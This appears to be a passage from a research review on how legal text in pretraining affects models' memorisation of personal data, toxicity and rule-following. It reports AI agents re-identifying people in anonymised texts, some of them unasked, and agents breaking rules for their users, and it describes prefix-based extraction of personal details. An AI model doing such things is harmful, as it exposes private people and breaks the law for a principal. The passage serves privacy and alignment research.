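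The missing experiment would test, on tasks like these, two generating models that differ only in whether their pretraining text included court records. It should include some tasks in which the agent ought to name someone, such as the official who handles a complaint.

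## Does training on court records make models reveal personal data?

Training on court records can make a model reveal personal details from them, especially if a record appears many times in the training text. Wei and colleagues measured this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but no similar measurement seems to exist for the American decisions that dominate legal corpora. The records that might teach a model to use initials such as "J.D." also contain names, offences, illnesses and family disputes that it might repeat.

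### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text. To test for it, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage, called a prefix, and compare what it writes next with the original. For example, if a judgment says that an applicant named Anna Berg was born in 1961, a researcher enters the judgment up to "born in" and checks whether the model writes "1961".

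A correct answer could also be a guess. For example, models can often infer a person's nationality from their name. Researchers therefore run the same test on similar passages that the model never saw, and count only the difference as memorisation.

The result also depends on how strict the test is. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether they reproduced the continuation word for word. It also compared the models' loss on passages they had and hadn't seen. For some Wikipedia passages, the loss test detected memorisation after 4 copies, but the word-for-word test detected it only after 16. A model that fails to reproduce a record word for word may therefore still have retained part of it.

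A larger model, more copies of the text and a longer prompt each make memorisation more likely, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025).

### A test on human rights judgments

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies, human rights judgments and other material. Earlier researchers had marked the details about real people in the judgments. Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times each added document appeared, from 0 to 256, so they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of easy wording.

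For the judgments, the researchers gave the model all the text before a personal detail and checked whether it supplied the detail. With this much context, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, was right nearly 100 per cent of the time after only 16 copies. This figure combines the judgments and the invented biographies, so the rate for judgments alone may differ.

Memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. At any given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter ones. The smaller models had not memorised the inserted documents by the end of training if the documents appeared only in the first quarter. They memorised more if the documents appeared only in the last quarter than if they appeared throughout training.

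This test requires the attacker to have the text leading up to the detail, and someone who has that much of a public judgment can usually read the rest. A more realistic danger is that a user types only a person's name and the model outputs their medical history. Name-only prompts worked much less well on the invented biographies. Wei and colleagues could not try them on the judgments because the marked details were too ambiguous. For instance, a marked date could be a date of birth or the date of some other event.

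Rewording a record doesn't necessarily prevent memorisation. The researchers trained another model on paraphrased biographies, and it could still supply the personal details. For biographies with many versions, name-only prompts drew out these details more successfully from the large model trained on paraphrases than from the model trained on exact copies. This matters for court records because a trial judge, an appeal court and a later judge may each describe the same person's case in different words. Kandpal and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the Common Pile, but only where two documents shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences, so most retellings would remain.

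### How often Comma saw each record

Kandpal and colleagues did not report a memorisation test for the Comma models, but the number of times Comma v0.1-1T was trained on each source gives a rough idea of the risk. It was trained on court decisions once, and on Hansard and Regulations.gov six times.

Wei and colleagues found that the number of copies matters relative to the size of the corpus. Their 16 copies in 100 billion tokens equal one copy per 6.25 billion. Six copies of a Hansard debate in a trillion tokens equal one per 167 billion, about 27 times rarer. A court decision that appears once in a trillion tokens is 160 times rarer than Wei and colleagues' copies. The rates are the same for Comma v0.1-2T, which was trained on the same mixture twice.

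Comma is therefore unlikely to recite a detail that appears in only one court decision. The risk is greater for people whose cases come up in many decisions, such as the parties to a famous precedent, because later judges repeat their names and stories. The number of passes through the collection doesn't include this repetition.

The last stage of Comma's training contained no court decisions, which may have helped the model forget some of those in earlier stages. But that stage was only about 4 per cent of the run, while the models that forgot the inserted documents had three-quarters of their training left.

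Outside researchers could test this directly, since Kandpal and colleagues released the models and their training text. They could compare passages that Comma was trained on once with passages it was trained on six times. As a control, they could use decisions published after the corpus was complete.

### What corpus builders remove

The details that Kandpal and colleagues remove from court decisions barely overlap with those that federal courts require lawyers to redact. Their software replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but only in the filtered text used to train Comma. A developer who starts from the raw Common Pile has to repeat the masking.

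| Detail | Federal rule for civil filings | Filtered court decisions in the Common Pile | Pile of Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | Last four digits allowed | No filter | Checked for |
| Birth dates | Year allowed | No filter | As published |
| Children's names | Initials allowed | No filter | As published |
| Financial account numbers | Last four digits allowed | No filter | As published |
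| Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | Not covered | Replaced | As published |
| Adults' names | Not covered | No filter | As published |

Kandpal and colleagues' software therefore won't catch a child's name that a court failed to remove, but it will delete a government office's public phone number. About 900,000 of the corpus's decisions have some added protection because they come from CourtListener, an online archive that runs its own filter for social security numbers.

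The masking also varies by source. Kandpal and colleagues applied it to court decisions, Hansard, Regulations.gov and patents, but not to the Government Publishing Office's documents, which include congressional hearings. Comma trained on only a quarter of those documents, which limits how much personal data it saw, but a witness's phone number in that quarter would still be unmasked.

Henderson and colleagues removed less from Pile of Law. They used Microsoft's Presidio, a program that detects personal information, to check that no social security numbers remained, and otherwise kept the text as published. They did so partly because an automatic filter could delete facts by mistake, and some courts, including those of British Columbia, ask people who reproduce their judgments to make sure the copies are accurate and current.

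Masking names would also damage legal citations, because lawyers identify cases by the parties' names. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a sentence beginning "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote". If both names were masked, a reader couldn't tell which case or judge the sentence refers to, and a model would learn much less law from it. Henderson and colleagues also wanted to leave the courts' own choices visible so that researchers could use them to build better filters.

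This is a good argument against deleting every name, but a weaker one against more selective masking. A filter could keep "Brown" in a citation and still remove a child witness's name from the facts of a new case, though telling the two apart is much harder than finding a phone number.

### Can models identify people in anonymised judgments?

Removing a name protects someone only if readers can't work it out from the rest of the judgment. Courts can't remove every clue, because a ruling may depend on some of them, such as whether the doctor in a malpractice case was a specialist. Newspaper coverage can expose people even without AI. Over a decade, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after convicted people were identified.

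*Anonymity at Risk?* tested whether language models could name the people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew the real names, so it checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified one person between them. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 rulings where other models' guesses looked most reasonable. It replied that the person was not in the text, which may reflect its privacy training more than a lack of knowledge.

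The researchers then used seven rulings whose subjects they had already identified by hand from newspaper articles. No model could name any of these people from the ruling alone, even though the training data held enough information to identify all seven. GPT-4 identified five of the seven when a search program gave it relevant passages from about 1,700 articles, but it gave a full name in only one case.

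Two years later, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited this study as evidence that the risk was low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested 127 human rights judgments in which people had masked identifying details by hand. A search program found relevant background documents, and a language model used them to fill in the masked details one at a time. Another model then ranked the 127 possible names. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the smaller of the two language models they tried.

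| Background documents | Masked details recovered exactly | Correct name in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 32.3 |
| Court summaries and generated articles | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus other judgments | 14.3 | 29.1 |
| The same, plus the original judgment | 66.0 | 61.4 |

Even before the model filled anything in, the ranking program put the right name in its top ten 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for ten random guesses from 127 names, so the masked judgments still contained useful clues. More background documents helped the model recover details such as places and dates, but the right name reached the top ten slightly less often unless those documents included the original judgment.

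Outside the experiment, an attacker would rarely have such a short list of names. But the language models had at most 12 billion parameters and were weak by current standards. The court also publishes these judgments with the names included, so some may already have been in the models' pretraining data.

Current agents are much better at identifying people in anonymised text, at least in text other than court records. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 anonymised interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. With web search, the five best systems correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28 per cent without searching, so what a model has memorised can also help it identify people.

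Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave limited protection. In a sample of interviews whose subjects the agents could identify before masking, at least one agent could still identify the subject in 85.3 per cent of cases afterwards. Instructing the agents to protect privacy cut their accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching.

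Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people without being asked. In a test on sparse film-rating data, agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method.

Most litigants are less publicly known than the people in Wen and Li's interviews, so agents would probably identify fewer of them, but defendants in widely reported trials may be just as easy to identify. There seems to be no published test of current search agents on anonymised judgments, and the low rates from 2023 and 2025 are weak evidence that such judgments are safe from re-identification today.

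### When a court seals or corrects a record later

Suppose a court seals a divorce ruling after a developer has trained a model on it. The developer can delete the ruling from the corpus, but this doesn't change the existing model or any copies that other people have downloaded. The sealing also makes the results of the prefix test more worrying. While the ruling was public, readers could look up anything the model revealed from it, but now the model may be one of the few remaining sources.

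A model can also miss corrections made after its training data was collected. If an appeal court overturned a conviction in 2025, after Kandpal and colleagues had collected the Common Pile, Comma may have learned about the conviction but not the reversal.

Under Pile of Law's removal process, the original publisher normally changes a record first, which keeps the corpus consistent with publishers' licences and removal rules. Henderson and colleagues take removal requests through Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and try to keep search engines from indexing the data. The process still relies on people finding out that their records are in the corpus.

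A developer can remove a record from a model by retraining the model without it, but this is expensive. Unlearning instead adjusts the existing model to suppress particular training text. This is difficult because the developer has to remove one person's details without making the model less accurate about other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that reducing the memorisation risk for one person can increase it for someone else. A developer who grants a removal request should therefore retest the model on other people's records too.

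European data protection law may give people a right to have their personal data erased from the model itself, as *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* points out. But *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) finds it unclear how anyone could fully exercise such a right over information held in a model's parameters. According to the European Data Protection Board, whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely someone is to be able to extract personal data from it. Prefix tests therefore provide legal as well as technical evidence, although a failed attempt to extract data doesn't prove that a better prompt would also fail.

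## Does formal legal and regulatory text make models less toxic or biased?

Training on company filings made two small models less likely to write abusive text. This is the closest we have to a causal result for formal text, but the filings are business documents written under securities law, not statutes or judgments. Their dry style may also explain the result better than any norms they contain. The effect of court judgments is harder to predict, because many quote abuse and some old ones state racial prejudice as law.

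Researchers mostly measure abuse with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how abusive or offensive a passage is. These classifiers can miss bias, which is a wider problem. For example, a model that never insults anybody may still describe every company director as a man.

### Two models trained on company filings

In *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy (2024) gathered more than 159 billion tokens of documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1996 to 2023. The documents include annual reports, fund prospectuses and attached credit agreements. Senior executives must certify their companies' disclosures, and investors harmed by a false statement can sue, so the writers have good reason to be careful.

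The researchers continued pretraining two base models on a billion tokens of this text. They chose Pythia-1.4B because of its reputation for toxic output, and Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model of similar size, because it produced relatively little. They then tested both models with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence openings from web pages. Of these openings, 22 per cent are already toxic. The model continues each opening until it starts a new line. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, scores the result from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

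| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Change | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.79% | 3.85% | −33% | 0.1297 | 0.1118 | −14% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.24% | 1.84% | −18% | 0.0901 | 0.0887 | −2% |

Pythia produced about 19 fewer toxic outputs per 1,000 prompts, and Phi-1.5 produced 4 fewer. Phi-1.5's average score hardly moved, so most of its writing was about as toxic as before. The cut-off also exaggerates small changes, since an output whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as toxic. The test used so many prompts that their selection is unlikely to explain the differences. But Wang and Levy trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

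They also used SafeNLP, which measures the probability a model assigns to harmful and harmless sentences about 13 demographic groups, so the result doesn't depend on what the model writes. The safety score is higher when the harmful sentences are less probable than the harmless ones. Scores rose by 6 to 21 per cent for Pythia and by 3 to 7 per cent for Phi-1.5, with exceptions for Jewish, Latino and Mexican people and people with physical disabilities.

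This result is harder to explain by style alone. The sentences all come from one machine-written collection, so a model adapted to business prose should assign lower probability to the harmless ones too. But the harmful sentences may still be less like business prose than the harmless ones.

Both models are very small by current standards. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports that toxicity rises with size within families of base models, so larger models may have more toxicity to reduce. Neither model went through post-training, which also reduces toxicity and could remove most of the difference.

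### How filings mention demographic groups

Wang and Levy also checked whether the filings were less toxic than web text. They searched for sentences containing terms such as "Asian" or "Catholic", and for each term drew the same number of sentences from C4, a widely used web corpus. They compared the average Perspective scores for the five most common terms in each of five categories, such as religion and nationality. Scores were 59 to 89 per cent lower in the filings, and every difference except the one for "heterosexual" was statistically significant. The table gives examples.

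| Term | Average score in filings | Average score in C4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 0.0111 | 0.1085 | −89.7% |
| Christian | 0.0096 | 0.0765 | −87.5% |
| Asian | 0.0122 | 0.0529 | −77.0% |
| Female | 0.0215 | 0.0665 | −67.7% |
| European | 0.0108 | 0.0264 | −59.1% |

The averages are low in both corpora because most sentences that mention a group are harmless. Many of those in the filings aren't about people. "Masculine" and "feminine" each occur in about two-thirds of the filings that contain any gender term, while "female" occurs in only a quarter. This is probably due to a stock contract clause under which masculine words include the feminine. "European" often describes a patent or a market. Training on thousands of such sentences can teach a model nothing about how to treat Europeans or women.

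The average scores may understate how much less abuse the filings contain than C4, because Perspective gave high scores to some factual sentences in the filings. In *BeanCounter*'s appendix, the filings' top-scoring sentence on religion is about diseases common among Ashkenazi Jews, and one of the top sentences on race describes African sleeping sickness. Other high-scoring sentences are about animal breeding or give examples of conduct that a company's ethics policy forbids. The top sentences from C4 are mostly insults aimed at a group.

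Text that contains less abuse can still be biased. Among filings with personal pronouns, 48.5 per cent used "he" or a related form and 29.8 per cent used "she". Wang and Levy warn that a model trained on these filings may write "he" more often. They also warn that filings can comply with the rules and still mislead, because companies want to look good to investors. Training on this text could therefore make a model less candid as well as more polite.

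### Norms or dry prose?

Wang and Levy suggest two reasons for the fall in toxic output. Companies and shareholders sometimes discuss contentious subjects at length while staying fairly civil, as in an exchange between a shareholder and PepsiCo's chief executive. Companies also explain what conduct would violate their ethics policies. In either case, the model would have learned something about how people should speak to each other.

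The researchers did not test these explanations, and such passages probably make up little of the training text. Four types of form, mainly financial reports, announcements and fund documents, supply 43.7 per cent of the corpus. It seems more likely that training made the models write more like a prospectus. For example, if a prompt stops halfway through a sentence about an angry neighbour, a model that continues with the neighbour's property tax will get a low toxicity score only because it changed the subject.

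Any extra training, not just training on formal text, might have shifted Pythia and Phi-1.5. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* reports that small amounts of further training on harmless data can significantly change how toxic a model's output is, although it studied models already trained as assistants.

A better experiment would train several copies of each model on a billion tokens of different text:

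- company filings, as before;
- filings without the ethics policies and shareholder discussions;
- patents or engineering manuals, which are just as dry but rarely discuss how to treat people;
- web text chosen to have the same average toxicity score as the filings.

If the patents reduced toxic output as much as the filings did, the norms in the filings would not be needed to explain the result. If removing the ethics policies and discussions made the effect much smaller, Wang and Levy's explanation would be more plausible. Human readers should also judge whether each continuation stays on topic and keeps the prompt's informal tone, since a classifier scores a civil reply and an irrelevant one the same.

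The experiment should also track general ability, because a model that has become worse at following a passage may produce less abuse for that reason alone. Phi-1.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.0 to 12.5 per cent after training on filings. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10 per cent, and the model lost most of its small lead over chance. Pythia's scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.

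### The claim that KL3M models are less toxic

273 Ventures, the legal technology company that built the first KL3M models, says they are less toxic than other models, but the published descriptions give few details. VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter version produced much less toxic output than other small models, including Microsoft's Phi-2. The evidence was a chart from 273 Ventures, and the article's text gives no figures.

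The ALEA Institute, which now maintains the models, repeats the claim. Its pages *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* and *kl3m-170m Model* both list "empirically lower toxicity and bias" as a feature, but give no figures and name no model for comparison. A third page, *kl3m-002-520m (Draft) Model* (2024), links the same words to a separate code repository on toxicity, which may contain measurements. Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz co-founded 273 Ventures and are among the researchers behind the KL3M corpus, so the company and the institute are not independent sources.

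The claim is plausible because company filings make up most of the KL3M corpus, and the same kind of text reduced toxic output in Wang and Levy's models. But 273 Ventures compared finished models that differed in much more than their legal text. It trained KL3M on a curated selection of documents, and its staff reviewed 10,000 of them by hand. Careful selection could have lowered toxicity whatever the documents were about.

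Style is again a possible explanation, because a model that tends strongly towards statutory prose would seldom produce an insult. The 3.7-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 2.00 on legal text and 18.25 on a Wikipedia test. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. When the ALEA Institute gave this model the words "Under this", all three of its continuations read like a statute, though the example is weak evidence because the phrase invites legal language.

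Low toxicity was also not the project's main aim. Bommarito and colleagues argue that work on AI ethics focuses too much on openness and alignment and too little on the rights of the people who wrote the training text. KL3M's certification from the non-profit Fairly Trained likewise concerns permission to use the data, not how the models behave.

### Old judgments and polite prejudice

Wang and Levy's filings begin in 1996, but case law goes back centuries. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that descendants of enslaved Africans could not be American citizens. Henderson and colleagues call it the most notoriously racist decision in US history. The decision uses the same formal register as other rulings, so if dry prose makes a model less abusive, training on *Dred Scott* could make a model more polite while also leading it to associate race with legal status.

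A reader with legal training knows that the Fourteenth Amendment overturned Dred Scott v. Sandford in 1868, although the text of the 1857 opinion doesn't show this. A model can learn it from later cases and histories, but training on the opinion itself rewards the model for accurately predicting the court's racial claims, just as it does for any other holding.

Prejudice is also hard to detect when it is expressed without offensive words. Henderson and colleagues note that some definitions of toxicity include questions such as "But where are you from, originally?", which can convey prejudice. They cite work documenting such language in legal settings. Sometimes the bias is in the law that a judge has to apply.

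A researcher could test whether a model absorbs these attitudes by giving it matched sentences about defendants whose names suggest different races and comparing how probable it rates a guilty verdict. The test would be most informative as part of an ablation, which removes one source from a corpus and retrains the model. No one seems to have done this with court judgments and measured toxicity or bias. A second ablation that removed only judgments from before, say, 1970 would help separate the effect of legal writing from the effect of its age.

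### Using abuse and quoting it

Courts distinguish between using a slur to insult somebody and mentioning one that somebody else used, but Henderson and colleagues point out that not all definitions of toxicity do. When a judge quotes a slur as evidence, the text is toxic under a definition that covers any profanity or derogatory term, but not under one that requires an intention to insult.

Under other definitions of toxicity, a court judgment can count as toxic even if it contains no slurs. *Toxicity of the Commons*, a paper on public-domain training text, defines five kinds of toxicity, and Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* uses the same five. Four are biases based on race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability. The fifth is violence and abuse, which includes overly graphic descriptions of violence. A murder judgment may need such a description to explain why the killing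 was deliberate.

Filtering with a list of banned words misses the courts' distinction, because a slur matches whether the writer uses it or quotes it. A classifier that takes the whole sentence as input might do better, so Henderson and colleagues tested several on Supreme Court decisions.

### Toxicity classifiers on Supreme Court decisions

The classifiers often disagreed. Henderson and colleagues measured agreement between Perspective and a program called profanity-check with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

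κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the two programs agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each program flags 20 of 1,000 sentences and only 4 of these are the same, they agree on 968 sentences, so *p*ₒ is 0.968. But two programs that each flagged 2 per cent of sentences at random would agree on about 96.1 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.18. On real Supreme Court sentences, agreement was very low for old cases and higher for more recent ones, whose language is closer to the text that developers use to train such programs.

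Henderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with single sentences from three cases. The one from *Dred Scott* denies citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans. The one from *Loving v. Virginia* quotes the law against interracial marriage that the court struck down. The one from *Hunter v. Erickson*, in which the court struck down a rule that made fair-housing laws harder to pass, reads "The majority needs no protection against discrimination." The scores run from 0 to 1.

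| Case | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

All four classifiers rated the sentence from *Loving* as more toxic than the one from *Dred Scott*, although only the *Dred Scott* sentence states racial exclusion as the court's own view. With a cut-off above 0.54, none of them would flag *Dred Scott*, while ToxiGen would flag both civil rights decisions. A filter can therefore keep a racist ruling and remove a ruling against racism, though three chosen sentences can't show how often this happens.

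In civil rights cases, the share of sentences that classifiers rated as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the courts were dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues think many of these decisions quoted racist laws before striking them down, but they did not count how many of the flagged sentences were quotations. Some may have been flagged because they used racial terms that were standard at the time.

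The amount of text given to a classifier also affects its score. The researchers took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added up to two sentences of context on each side. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points on average, so a sentence at 0.95 might drop to about 0.39. The context may have revealed that some of the sentences were quotations, but other passages were still plainly toxic, and the added text had only diluted the toxic sentence. Because the researchers started with the highest scores, almost any change would have lowered them somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

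The same weakness could have affected the results on company filings. Wang and Levy scored single sentences because they knew that classifiers do badly on long passages. But if sentences in filings are longer than those in C4, some of the difference may come from length. A model trained on filings may also write longer lines, which would lower its scores on RealToxicityPrompts even if it wrote the same amount of abuse. Comparing outputs of equal length would rule this out. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports significant discrepancies in how toxicity benchmarks behave, so a lower score on one should be checked against others.

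### What the Common Pile's filters may have removed

Kandpal and colleagues ran a toxicity filter and a length filter on the Common Pile's court decisions before training Comma. Together the filters removed roughly 180,000 decisions, about 2.7 per cent of the total. The text shrank from 78 to 77 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. These sizes are rounded, but they suggest that the removed decisions were shorter than average.

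Many of them were probably brief orders, such as a line dismissing an appeal, and a model loses little without these. The toxicity filter is a bigger concern because the decisions most likely to trigger it are those on harassment, hate crimes, sexual violence and discrimination, where judges have to describe what happened. These are also the decisions in which courts explain most directly why abuse is wrong.

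Even if the toxicity filter removed few decisions overall, it could have removed a large share of those in one area of law. Suppose that it removed 60,000 decisions, all from a group of 200,000 on these subjects. Comma would then have been trained without 30 per cent of the group, while old opinions that express prejudice in formal language stayed in the corpus. The text would have looked cleaner, but its treatment of race and sex would have been worse.

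Which decisions the filter removed depends on how it scores a document. If one toxic sentence is enough to remove a decision, *Loving* is at risk because of the law it quotes. If the filter scores the whole document, *Loving* is probably safe, because the quotation is a small part of a long opinion. The decisions at risk would then be short ones made up mostly of quoted threats or testimony. Henderson and colleagues warn that filtering whole documents could easily delete core civil rights cases, but their finding about context suggests that the longest of these might survive.

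Removing abusive text from the training data may also make later training less effective. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes experiments on models with a billion parameters, trained on different proportions of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more separately from other concepts, which could help developers suppress it in post-training. Court decisions might be a useful source of such text because they usually identify who spoke the abusive words and record what the court thought of them, but this is a guess because the experiments did not use legal text.

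The Common Pile is available in raw and filtered form, so researchers could list the decisions that the filters removed, set aside the very short ones, and sort the rest by subject and date. They could then train two small models, identical except that only one has those decisions in its training data, and test how often each writes abuse and how well it detects abuse in someone else's message.

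## Does legal text make models defer to authority or follow rules?

Current models apply legal rules consistently when asked to decide a case, but they often break a rule when they work for someone who would benefit from breaking it. The experiments behind both findings compared finished models and did not vary the legal text in their training, so they don't show whether statutes and judgments contributed to either result.

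### Three behaviours that can conflict

Suppose an AI agent operates the gate of a public park where a by-law bans all vehicles. If the agent lets a friend's car in because the mayor's office asks, but would have refused the same request from a visitor, it is deferring to authority. If it keeps the gate shut against an ambulance, it is following the by-law literally, even though the council never meant to stop ambulances. If the city wants a concert stage in the park by tomorrow, and the agent has the crew carry the parts in by hand although lorries would be quicker, it is pursuing a goal within the law.

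These behaviours can conflict. An agent that always deferred to the mayor would break the by-law, and one that strictly followed the by-law would keep the ambulance out. A single score for "rule-following" would not distinguish between these behaviours.

Some deference is also correct. If the by-law lets a park warden admit vehicles, the agent should open the gate when the warden asks. A test of deference therefore needs someone with high rank but no power over the matter.

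### What each genre might teach

Statutes may not make a model more obedient, even though they look more like commands than other legal text does, because many of them restrict what officials may do. They may also do little to make an agent follow the law, since very few describe anyone complying, and in the experiments on invented rules, models learned more from worked examples than from general descriptions. Statutes could make a model read rules more literally, because they state rules without the difficult cases that test them.

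In judicial opinions, judges often ask what lawmakers were trying to achieve, which should make a model trained on them interpret rules less literally. Opinions contain examples of both deferring to authority and limiting it. A trial judge follows a higher court's precedent even when she thinks it is wrong, but judges also rule that police forces and governments have exceeded their powers. In a dissent, a judge openly rejects the majority's reasoning, although the majority's decision still binds the parties. A model that learned from all these examples might defer to offices and procedures more than to individuals.

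A lawyer writing a brief starts from the result the client wants and looks for a reading of the law that allows it. A model trained on thousands of briefs could therefore become better at finding reasons why a rule does not apply to its user.

Case law also overrepresents misconduct. A tax fraud may produce several judgments that describe the scheme in detail, while ordinary tax payment produces none. Most criminal judgments connect the violation with a conviction, and a model may learn that connection, but it may also simply learn how fraud works. The experiments on stories about badly behaved AIs found effects in both directions, depending on when in training the researchers added the stories, so they don't support a confident prediction about case law.

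### The hypothesis of law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, was already writing about "law-following AI" when Henderson and colleagues released Pile of Law in 2022. In a comment on their work, *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*, he explained that he had expected models fine-tuned on legal data to behave better by legal standards in certain ways and to be able to help other AI systems comply with the law. He took the experiments on initials and "Jane Doe" as evidence of better behaviour.

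That reading is generous, since neither model had to write anything for a user. But O'Keefe called the result only "a very weak form of legal rule-learning". He wrote that a full system would need much more information about facts and law, and would have to analyse the legal consequences of an action explicitly instead of picking up statistical trends. Engineers would also have to build it into agents, he added, so that it constrained the agents' actions.

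O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, developed the idea into a proposal for agents that can do a human expert's computer work. Such agents could commit many of the crimes and civil wrongs that people commit with computers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, restates the core claim that an agent should refuse an illegal action even when it would benefit the person the agent works for. This claim is based on the law on human agents such as employees, who remain responsible for the laws they break on an employer's behalf. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents refuse illegal actions before entrusting them with public power.

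Under the proposal, AI systems would therefore defer less to individuals and be more loyal to the law. The proposal is also tentative. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step", and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describe the technology as "plausibly desirable".

Law-following AI is now part of a wider field. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including O'Keefe and Henderson, survey attempts to use law's rules, interpretive methods and institutions in designing AI systems. Among many other measures, they suggest adding statutes, opinions, briefs and compliance manuals to pretraining data, or repeating the legal text already there. They report no test of this and treat the effect of existing legal text on models as an open question. Their other measures include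 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), output filters and post-training, any of which could work even if pretraining on law had no effect.

### Objections to law as a guide

Law covers only part of what people expect of one another, and a system could obey every law and still treat its users badly. Kolt and colleagues accept this and present legal compliance as a minimum to which developers must add other standards.

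Law is also ambiguous, and lawyers disagree about what it means. Kolt and colleagues reply that any instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including the documents developers already write for their models, and that courts at least have methods for settling such disputes. This is a good reply for a system that looks up current law and applies those methods. It is weaker for pretraining, because the text includes both sides' briefs and decisions that later courts overturned, and the documents often don't show which reading courts ultimately accepted.

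Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues argue that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about, say, a tax law that harms a minority with little political power. A system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, so they suggest universal human rights in international law as one possible guide. The same problem arises when training on old American case law, which includes carefully reasoned opinions enforcing slavery and segregation. A model could learn from these opinions to apply laws even when they are unjust.

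Perfect compliance can also do harm, because lawmakers write most rules for people and expect to enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. They want AI systems to respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, perhaps by accepting the law as a standard rather than only avoiding penalties. If any legal text can teach this, it is most likely judicial opinions, since judges discuss the purposes of laws and defences such as necessity.

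### How models decide cases

Legal scholars call a judge a formalist if she applies rules and precedents even when she dislikes the result, and a realist if fairness, policy or sympathy also influences her decisions. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested where GPT-5 falls by giving it a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges.

In the case, a passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and the court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials describe it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies. The experimenters wrote eight versions of the case, varying where the court sits, where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic. In four versions the court sits in Wyoming, where it must use the law of the place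 of the accident. In the other four it sits in South Dakota, where it must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the experimenters' answer in all 200 runs. The human judges reached it 52 per cent of the time. Part of the gap arises because the judges were spread unevenly across the versions. If each version counts equally, as it did for GPT-5, the judges' figure rises to 61 per cent. Weighted this way, they reached the expected answer about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's firm rule and 45 per cent under South Dakota's looser standard.

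Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota versions have only one right answer, so the judges' "errors" may often be reasonable uses of discretion. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31 per cent of cases when it was the expected answer in 46 per cent. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

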